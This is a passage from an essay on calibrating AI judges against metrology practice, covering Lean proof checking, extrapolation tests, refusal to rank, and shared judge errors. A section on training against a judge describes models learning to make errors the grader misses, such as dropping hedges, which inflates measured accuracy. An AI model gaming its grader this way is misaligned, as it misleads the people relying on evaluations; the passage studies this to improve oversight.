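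Outcomes can settle questions that people cannot answer in advance, such as whether an investment will pay off. In *ValueBlindBench*, a protocol for judging the reasons AI systems give for investment decisions, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) describe two problems with using returns to judge those reasons. The first is that returns may take months or years to arrive, by which time developers may have replaced the model. The second is that returns over periods shorter than several years contain about as much noise as signal. A profitable trade may have been luck, so a single outcome is a poor label for the reasoning behind it.

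Proof checkers avoid both problems. In November 2026, two AI companies released machine-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which one calculates by picking a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplying the chosen numbers, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The *determinant* uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. As Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), calculating the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. The theorem is that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent.

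Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It does not need to understand the proof's strategy, so it can establish that a theorem is true even though it is much simpler than the proof's author. The author's capability therefore sets no upper limit on Lean's range. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports an example in which a Claude model found a proof and wrote both a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code.

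### What a proof checker leaves ungraded

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. One natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

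For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to compare the Lean definitions of the permanent, circuits and circuit size with the usual ones. This is usually far less work than following the proof. Xena describes a Lean proof of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in which the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that a reader must check to know what the theorem says. That is still a lot for specialists to read. *VeriBench* likewise found that stating the right theorem about a program was at least as big an obstacle as proving it.

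The formal statement may also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. Xena estimates that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture in algebra, for example, the code proves one of the corollaries. An evaluator who labelled every paper with Lean code as correct would, in these cases, be relying on a check of a different claim.

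The checker is a reference that can have faults. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean's core, which decides whether a proof is valid. Other programs can repeat the check, much as a laboratory compares one standard with another. Anthropic used two independent checkers on its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and reports that the proof's 13 million lines rely on only three standard axioms.

These checks provide excellent labels for whether a theorem is true. However, an AI judge usually grades an answer written for people, and the written argument can contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids. Lean also mostly supplies labels for correct claims, which help measure a judge's sensitivity. A failed attempt at a Lean proof does not establish that a claim is wrong, because it may mean only that nobody has found the right code. To measure specificity, an evaluator needs answers with known errors,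 such as claims whose negation somebody has proved. A sign error has led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which came with Lean code, but three examples are far too few for this measurement.

Lean also doesn't assess how strong, clear or useful a result is. It accepts both proofs of VP ≠ VNP without ranking them. Both show that the number of operations grows faster than any polynomial, but Anthropic's lower bound is higher, with log *n* raised to the power 4/3 in the exponent, compared with 5/4 in OpenAI's.

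AI proofs can be very hard to understand, even when software has checked them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's paper proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, impossible to read without help from AI. A Lean check accompanies that proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof, but its author released it only as code, without a paper explaining the ideas.

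The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he argues that this is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians know a result is true only after they have studied it and convinced themselves. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, some researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write an explanation. In those cases, a judge meant to reward explanation would have Lean's label but no explanation to grade yet.

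### Rehearsing the extrapolation

A laboratory can also test its extrapolation method by using only part of its calibrated range, extrapolating to a value it already knows, and comparing the two. The WindEFCY team did this with its 20 kN·m transducer. The test is informative if the extrapolation is similar in size to the real one and the same causes of error operate in both.

For an AI judge, the evaluator would calibrate on weaker models, predict the judge's errors on a stronger one, and then check the prediction against trusted labels for the stronger model. Suppose five models answer the same test questions and score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The evaluator compares the judge's errors on questions of similar difficulty. With 300 labelled incorrect answers from each of the four weaker models, the judge's specificity is 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.77.

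Before seeing any labels for the strongest model, the evaluator writes down two predictions. If the judge's specificity does not depend on the author, the best estimate is the average, 0.815. If the downward trend continues, the estimate is 0.74. The evaluator then labels 300 of the strongest model's incorrect answers and finds a specificity of 0.68.

| Prediction | Predicted specificity | Difference from the result | Difference that chance could explain |
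|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.815 | 0.135 | about 0.06 |
| Trend continues | 0.74 | 0.06 | about 0.08 |

The test rules out the assumption of no change, which an evaluator makes when reusing an old calibration. It does not rule out the trend, but 300 labels per model are too few to show that the trend is accurate. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and the strongest model is right 70% of the time, assuming no change would overstate the model's accuracy by about six points, and extrapolating the trend would overstate it by about three.

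One rehearsal gives only one prediction error, so the evaluator could also calibrate on the two weakest models and predict the third, then calibrate on the weakest three and predict the fourth. If the errors grow with capability, the allowance for the next model should be larger than the largest error seen so far. The evaluator should choose the prediction rule before any of these tests, because trying many rules and keeping the best would make the errors look smaller than they will be on a new model.

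Some published experiments come close to this test. Fiedler corrected Gemma 3's pass rate with error rates from Qwen's answers, which in effect tested the no-change assumption. The assumption failed badly in biology, but the two models had similar accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about a large step in capability. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested a larger step, but did not try to predict their judges' loss of accuracy from the weaker models' answers.

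Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models grade one another, which produced the kind of data a fuller test would need. An evaluator could hide the results for answers written by the strongest models, fit each judge's error rates to the remaining results, and try to predict the hidden ones. This would take little work because the questions already have known answers.

A rehearsal needs trusted labels for the held-out model's outputs, so it is easiest on tasks with an answer key, but people most want to use judges on tasks without one. Using the error observed on multiple-choice questions to estimate the error on essays or research plans is a second extrapolation, from one kind of task to another.

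A rehearsal may also end before the point where the judge's behaviour changes. If all five models are weaker than the judge, the test cannot show what happens when an author is stronger. The evaluator could cover that case with a smaller judge, but would then be testing a different instrument, as the WindEFCY team did in relying on a much smaller transducer.

### Reporting "above range"

In a drug assay, a concentration above the calibrated range is a "non-reportable result". The laboratory dilutes the sample and measures it again instead of reporting a figure extrapolated from the calibration curve. It also records the reason for the repeat measurement.

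The top of the range can also change from run to run, because the laboratory prepares samples of known concentration for each run. In an example from ICH's slides, the highest reportable concentration was normally 25,000 ng/ml. In two of six runs, the known sample at that concentration failed its check, so the limit for those runs fell to 10,000 ng/ml. In another run, too many known samples failed, and the laboratory had to reject all of that run's results. The assay also included a known sample at 50,000 ng/ml, but only to help fit the curve, so the laboratory could not report a patient's concentration between 25,000 and 50,000 ng/ml even though it had readings from known samples at both ends.

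This practice works if the instrument shows that a sample is too concentrated. It usually does, because the signal is higher than that of the most concentrated known sample. But with the hook effect, the signal from a very concentrated sample can fall back into the normal range, so the laboratory gets no warning. AI judges have a similar problem, since a pass rate of 85% looks normal whether or not the judge can follow the answers. An evaluator therefore needs some other sign that the result is unreliable.

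ValueBlindBench uses disagreement between judges, along with other checks, and can refuse to issue a ranking. Chang and colleagues gave four language models 60 minutes of cryptocurrency prices, the state of a portfolio and a set of limits. The models decided what to trade and explained why, and three of them also served as judges, scoring each explanation from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Agreement between judges, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences in score more heavily, determined what the team could report:

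- At 0.4 or above, it could publish a ranking.
- From 0.2 up to 0.4, it could report only a problem with the judges or the rubric.
- Below 0.2, it had to stop and publish no ranking.

The team fixed these limits before scoring, so it could not lower them to rescue a result. It also repeated the ranking with each judge left out in turn, and added 100 artificial explanations of known quality. Each claim finally receives a verdict that records its scope, the judges' agreement, the stability of the result, the outcome of the tests with artificial explanations, and the permitted level of publication.

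Over 1,000 ordinary decisions, overall agreement was 0.72, well above the limit. All three judges, including the two from other companies, ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. But the other three models' average scores differed by less than 0.03 points, and their order changed when the team left out Claude as a judge. A fourth judge from another company found no clear difference between the two models it compared. Chang and colleagues therefore did not assign second to fourth place, although an ordinary leaderboard would have.

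They also made no headline claim about awareness of the portfolio's limits, a criterion on which agreement was only 0.20. This was sensible, because when the team rewrote the scoring instructions to require explicit arithmetic and had one judge grade a sample again, Qwen3 moved ahead of Claude on that criterion.

The artificial explanations showed that the judges, though they agreed with one another, were marking down good reasoning for being brief. Ordinary explanations scored 4.35 on average. Artificial ones that were long, confident and wrong scored 1.44, as they should have, but artificial ones that were correct and short, at most 60 tokens (words or parts of words), scored only 1.54. This mattered for the ranking because 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were below 60 tokens, compared with none of Claude's. The team kept Claude in first place but said that the result applied to this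 rubric and did not show that Claude was the best investor.

A refusal in ValueBlindBench therefore differs from an "above range" result in a drug assay, because the protocol does not compare the models with those in an earlier calibration set and has no human labels or returns to calibrate the judges against. Chang and colleagues argue that human experts cannot supply the ground truth either, since they too must judge before the returns are known. Checking agreement can detect a judge that behaves differently from the others, but not an error they all share.

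A much stronger model could produce such an error. If its mistakes were too subtle for any judge on the panel to catch, the judges would all accept its flawed answers and agree perfectly. An evaluator would therefore need another check that does not depend on agreement. One option is to compare the new model's score on a separate test with the highest score among the calibration set's authors. The invented mathematics judge, calibrated on authors scoring up to 62%, would then return "above range" for a model that scores 80%, however well the panel agreed.

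## Where the comparison with instruments fails

A kitchen scale obeys known physics, reads in grams and leaves the flour unchanged. An AI judge has none of these advantages, so a convention that works for scales may not work for judges. Six objections follow from this, some of which rule out a particular convention, while others are reasons to apply one more strictly.

### No law predicts a judge's errors

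Weidinger and colleagues could extend their torque transducer's calibration line from 1.1 to 5 MN·m because steel twists in proportion to the load until it yields. Nobody has a comparable law for the errors an AI judge will make on outputs it has not yet graded.

The edit tests by Chen and colleagues show how uneven a judge's responses can be. The table lists each kind of edit that made a scientific claim go further beyond its evidence, with the typical change in length and how often the edit changed a judge's verdict, averaged over seven judges.

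| Edit | Median change in length | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "most" for "some" | 3.2% | 44.5% |
| Extension to another domain | 8.8% | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 13.0% | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 7.0% | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 4.2% | 21.0% |

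A scale responds equally to 10 g of flour and 10 g of sugar. These judges, by contrast, noticed a stronger quantifier twice as often as a missing "may", although both edits are small. Chen and colleagues sort the seven kinds of edit into those that widen what a claim covers and those that state it more firmly. This grouping is useful and accounts for about 40% of the variation in detection rates between the kinds, but it would not predict the rate for an eighth. The judges were also mostly small models, and each rate comes from only 25 to 49 edits.

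Metrologists can calibrate without a physical law that links the signal to the quantity being measured. In ligand binding assays, laboratories fit an S-shaped curve mainly because it matches the known samples. The curve is good enough between the lowest and highest known concentrations, and under ICH's guideline laboratories may not report results beyond them. The lack of a law therefore does not rule out calibrating an AI judge within a range, although an output within that range may still contain a kind of error that the calibration set lacks.

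Given this objection, an evaluator cannot justify using a formula to calculate a larger uncertainty outside the calibration range, because every such formula assumes something about how the relation continues there. The evaluator can still base an allowance on how far off earlier predictions were, but has no theory to support it. A ban on extrapolation is therefore more necessary for AI judges than for torque transducers.

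### Verdicts and capability have no unit

The simplest rule for the torque transducer multiplied its relative uncertainty by 5/1.1, the ratio of the target torque to the highest calibrated one. This ratio is meaningful because torque has a true zero and a unit, which capability lacks. Suppose the strongest author in a judge's calibration set scores 62% on a mathematics test and a new model scores 80%. The new model's score is 1.3 times as high, its error rate is lower by a factor of 1.9, and its odds of solving a problem are 2.5 times as high. The test provides no basis for choosing among these ratios, so the rule could produce three different uncertainties.

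Trend lines have the same weakness. In the invented rehearsal with five models, the judge's specificity was 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.77 for authors scoring 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. A straight line through these values predicts 0.67 for a model scoring 95%. If the evaluator instead plots specificity against the log odds of the author's score, a straight line fits the same four values to within about 0.001 but predicts 0.59.

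Metrologists have long worked with properties that lack a unit. The 2023 draft of the vocabulary maintained by OIML and its partner organisations defines an *ordinal quantity* as one whose values can be ranked, but whose differences and ratios have no empirical meaning. Its examples include the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and a patient's rating of pain from 0 to 5. A judge's score from 1 to 5 is much like the pain rating.

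Engineers calibrate ordinal instruments too. To find the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into it with a specified force and converts the depth of the dent into a number. Laboratories check these machines with steel blocks of certified hardness, and the scale is intended for values from about 20 to 70. The range is usable even though a steel rated 60 is not twice as hard as one rated 30. For very hard materials, engineers switch to another Rockwell scale with a different force instead of extending this one. Similarly, an evaluator might need a new rubric for much stronger models, and should not treat the old and new scores as a single scale.

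The lack of a unit for a judge's scores weakens linear corrections. Multiplying the scores by 1.36, as in the example from customer-service calls, assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Item response theory can place the scores on a scale with meaningful differences, but only by assuming a particular shape for the judge's response curve.

Pass-or-fail verdicts are closer to what the draft calls *nominal properties*, such as blood groups, which can only be the same or different. Determining one is an *examination* rather than a measurement, and the draft has separate entries for calibrating an examining system and for tracing its results to a reference. An example of an examining system is a camera combined with a neural network that identifies the characters on a page. The draft expresses the quality of a result as the probability that it matches the reference value,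 but describes this idea as less well established than measurement uncertainty. An AI judge needs two such probabilities, sensitivity and specificity, because a single one would depend on what share of the answers it judges are correct.

Metrologists disagree about where these properties belong. One commenter asked the JCGM drafters to count them as quantities and drop the separate chapter. The drafters refused, partly because the change would contradict a century of usage. In the 2026 draft, ISO keeps the chapter and renames the probability "examination uncertainty". The working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According to the JCGM minutes, one of its conclusions was that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination.

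A model's accuracy is less problematic than a single verdict, because accuracy is a share of answers, and 80% is twice 40%. This objection therefore doesn't affect the Rogan–Gladen correction. It doesn't affect the range statement either, since an evaluator only needs to rank scores to establish that a model scores above every author in the calibration set. But it does invalidate any rule that multiplies an uncertainty by the distance from the range.

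### Nobody can supply trusted labels above the range

PTB built a larger machine when it needed a reference for 5 MN·m, but an evaluator who needs labels for a proof that no expert can follow cannot get them by hiring more experts. Even on easier problems, experts may disagree about which answers are right.

However, a reference value does not have to be a true value. Metrologists also use *conventional values*, which people adopt by agreement for a purpose. For example, the standard acceleration of free fall is fixed at 9.80665 m/s², although gravity varies from place to place. In other cases, a procedure defines the measurand. The measured activity of the enzyme alanine transaminase in blood depends on the procedure used, so clinical chemists specify one, and only results from that procedure are comparable.

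A majority vote among annotators gives a conventional value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests AI judges on datasets in which 100 people labeled every item. The annotators decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On some items they all agreed, and on others they split almost evenly among the three answers. When the split is nearly even, the majority label records a slight preference, as Kohli acknowledges. Asking another 1,000 people would measure that preference more precisely but would not make it more correct.

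Annotators sometimes disagree because the definition of what they are judging is incomplete. OIML's draft gives the example of a rod whose ends are uneven by up to a millimetre. Unless the points to measure between are specified, many values for its length are equally true, however good the ruler. Chen and colleagues had this problem with edits that describe something in a claim more precisely. In one batch of 46 edits to length, one annotator judged that 32 changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never judged that an edit did. The instructions did not specify whether a more precise description counts as such a change. The team had decided in advance to treat any kind of edit with agreement below 75% as not measurable, so it excluded these edits instead of taking the majority judgment.

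Definitions are often missing. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of generated text, which found that researchers defined the same criteria inconsistently or not at all. They also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human labels can be artificially high when the human labelers are very uncertain.

An evaluator could instead define the reference by a procedure, for example by calling a proof "accepted" if two mathematicians find no error in eight hours. Different teams could then compare their results. But the mathematicians are effectively an instrument too, with their own range. If they catch nearly all of a weak model's errors but only half of a strong model's, the procedure gives labels of different quality for the two models. Calibrating a judge against these labels would carry the labels' errors over to the judge.

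Disputed labels weaken traceability because the result can be traced only to an agreement or a procedure, and the evaluator should say so. When experts cannot follow the answers, evaluators cannot calibrate the judge against human labels. They must find references that do not depend on human graders or decline to report a result.

### Models adapt to the judge

A weight does not change because someone plans to weigh it. Measuring an object can still disturb it, and metrologists correct for the effect when they know its size. For example, a voltmeter draws a small current from a battery, which lowers the battery's voltage. If a 9 V battery has an internal resistance of 100 Ω, a poor voltmeter with a resistance of 900 Ω will read 8.1 V. Anyone who knows both resistances can calculate the original 9 V from that reading.

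The change is more dangerous when somebody profits from the reading. Laboratories used to estimate the protein in milk from its nitrogen content. Before a scandal broke in China in 2008, some suppliers watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to bring the reading back up. The tests measured nitrogen correctly, but the milk made about 300,000 children ill. Recalibrating the nitrogen test would not have helped, so laboratories had to start testing for melamine.

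Training a model against a judge creates a similar incentive. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Of every 100 answers, 40 contain errors the judge detects and 10 contain errors it misses, so the judge's specificity is 0.80. Developers then train the model to raise the judge's scores, and 20 of the detectable errors disappear. In 10 of these cases the model learns to answer correctly, and in the other 10 it learns to make an error the judge misses.

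| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 60 |
| Errors the judge sees | 40 | 20 |
| Errors the judge misses | 10 | 20 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy estimated with the old calibration | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The model has improved by 10 points, but the old calibration shows an improvement of 27. No formula like the one for the battery would correct this, because the evaluator does not know what share of the errors that seem to have gone are still there but can no longer be detected by the judge. Ordinary changes between models may raise or lower a judge's error rates, but training pushes the error in one direction because it favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

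Chen and colleagues also note briefly that a model trained on a judge's preferences may exploit any difference the judge cannot detect. They trained no models, but their results suggest that a model could learn to delete "may" from its claims, because doing so would change these judges' verdicts only about one time in five.

A model trained on a flawed grader's labels does not always reproduce the grader's flaws. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 pairs of models in which a strong model learned from labels written by a weaker one. The strong models gained most on tasks where they differed most from their weaker supervisors, which suggests that they combined the labels with their own knowledge. This result offers limited reassurance, because the strong models imitated a fixed set of labels, whereas a model rewarded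 for each new answer can search for answers that the judge overrates.

If a model was trained against a judge, the objection means that evaluators cannot reuse any calibration made before the training. They have more need of fresh labels, because they can only measure how far the error rates have moved by using them. Evaluators can also use a different judge for the final grading, which helps to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

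### Judges share their errors

If nine people weigh the same bag on nine scales, averaging the readings partly cancels the scales' individual faults. But if the owners all adjusted their scales with the same faulty weight, the average keeps the error from that weight. AI judges often share errors in this way, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data.

Kohli measured the effect with nine models from seven families. For each judge, he recorded which of 1,000 items it got wrong, and then calculated the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

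*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With *k* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The table gives results for three tests of reasoning about sentences (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) and for RewardBench's pairs of answers. The last column is a prediction for judges who have similar individual error rates but err independently.

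| Test | Independent votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

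Disputed labels may explain part of this. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 choose another, nine judges that side with the 45 are counted as making nine identical errors. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. People are not independent either. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

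A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. The two results are compatible because the formula measures how much the judges repeat one another, while a panel's advantage over its best member also depends on how unequal the members are. A majority can outvote one very good judge. Kohli also used the labels to identify the best judge, which a user without labels could not do.

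Laboratories account for shared errors by adding a correlation term when they combine uncertainties, and the formula for *n*ₑ does the same for a panel. The objection therefore weakens the rule for independent contributions, but it has a known remedy, which requires labelled items to estimate *ρ*.

Errors that the judge shares with the model it grades are a more serious problem. If both get the same fact wrong, the judge passes the model's wrong answer. Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions, each asked once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar two models' choices were, and had the judges grade the free-form answers without an answer key.

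The team's measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, but its chance level is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would agree about 65% of the time if their answers were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the team controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

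Leaving the judge's own family out of the comparison is not enough. In Kohli's panel, the two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44. A range statement could instead give the measured similarity between the judge and each model whose answers it judges. This makes the list of conditions longer but also more necessary, because Goel and colleagues found, in models released by early 2025, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend still holds, newer models will share more of the judge's mistakes than the older models it was calibrated on, which may be one reason specificity tends to fall.

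Errors can also cluster within a single judge's work. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required elements. The judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, or 4.7%. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 3.7% to 5.7%. But the errors were concentrated in particular questions, and an interval that allows for this is about twice as wide, from 2.6% to 6.9%. The 1,800 labels therefore give much less information than 1,800 independent labels would, and the same may be true of other calibration sets with many answers to few questions.

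### A judge may measure the wrong thing

The nitrogen test for milk was well calibrated for nitrogen. A judge can likewise agree well with labels that reflect something other than quality, and calibrating it against those labels would give precise but misleading results.

To test how well surface features alone predict the labels, Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and character patterns. Each predictor compared two answers to the same prompt and predicted which one the label marked as better, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

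| Set of labels | Correct guesses from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A judge that matches 67% of MT-Bench's human votes has therefore not shown that it can assess content. The votes may partly reflect a preference for longer answers, and the test cannot distinguish this from a flaw in the benchmark. RewardBench's creators had tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring longer answers. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the bias instead of removing it. The preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of the released pairs, so always choosing the shorter one is right in 59.7%. RM-Bench did best, probably because its creators wrote every answer in three styles.

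Chemists guard against this kind of mistake by measuring a *blank*, a sample without the substance of interest. If the blank gives a reading, something else is producing the signal. Evaluators could run a similar check on a set of labels by reporting the score of a predictor based on surface features beside the judge's score.

The edit tests check the judge rather than the labels, and they revealed large differences between judges. With thresholds set so that each judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts after harmless edits, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the edits that overstated a claim, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. Llama 4 Scout would have scored at least as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of consistency alone. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain, by 12 percentage points on average. A judge used to catch overconfident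 scientific writing would therefore miss many overconfident claims.

Some evaluators look for a shortcut in *classical test theory*, which psychologists developed to assess exams and questionnaires. It treats a score as a true value plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. Several of its statistics need no trusted labels. One of them is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, for tests with *K* items marked right or wrong:

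KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*σ*²).

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that satisfy item *i*, and *σ*² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others.

Zhu calculated the coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 science answers and got 0.5223. He had constructed the answers himself and knew which elements each one contained, so he could also calculate it for error-free verdicts, which gave 0.5231. A reader who considered the judge mediocre because it scored 0.52 would have to say the same of a perfect grader. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

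Reliability depends on the objects measured as well as on the instrument. Suppose a kitchen scale's readings scatter by 1 g. If the bags of flour being weighed also differ by about 1 g, half of the variation in the readings is error and the reliability is 0.5. If the bags differ by about 10 g, the reliability of the same scale is 0.99. Metrologists avoid this problem by stating the uncertainty in grams, which does not depend on how much the bags differ. Sensitivity and specificity have a similar advantage.

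Zhu's criticism also applies to the 0.7 minimum that Choi and colleagues set for marginal reliability. The same judge could fall below it on a set of similar answers and pass on a more varied set.

Evaluators can still calibrate a judge when its validity is in question, but they need trusted labels even more and must examine those labels before they calibrate anything. In Zhu's study, the labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, which KR-20 could not show. Of the judge's 85 errors, 25 came from just 5 of the 130 checklist lines, so an evaluator would know which lines to rewrite first.
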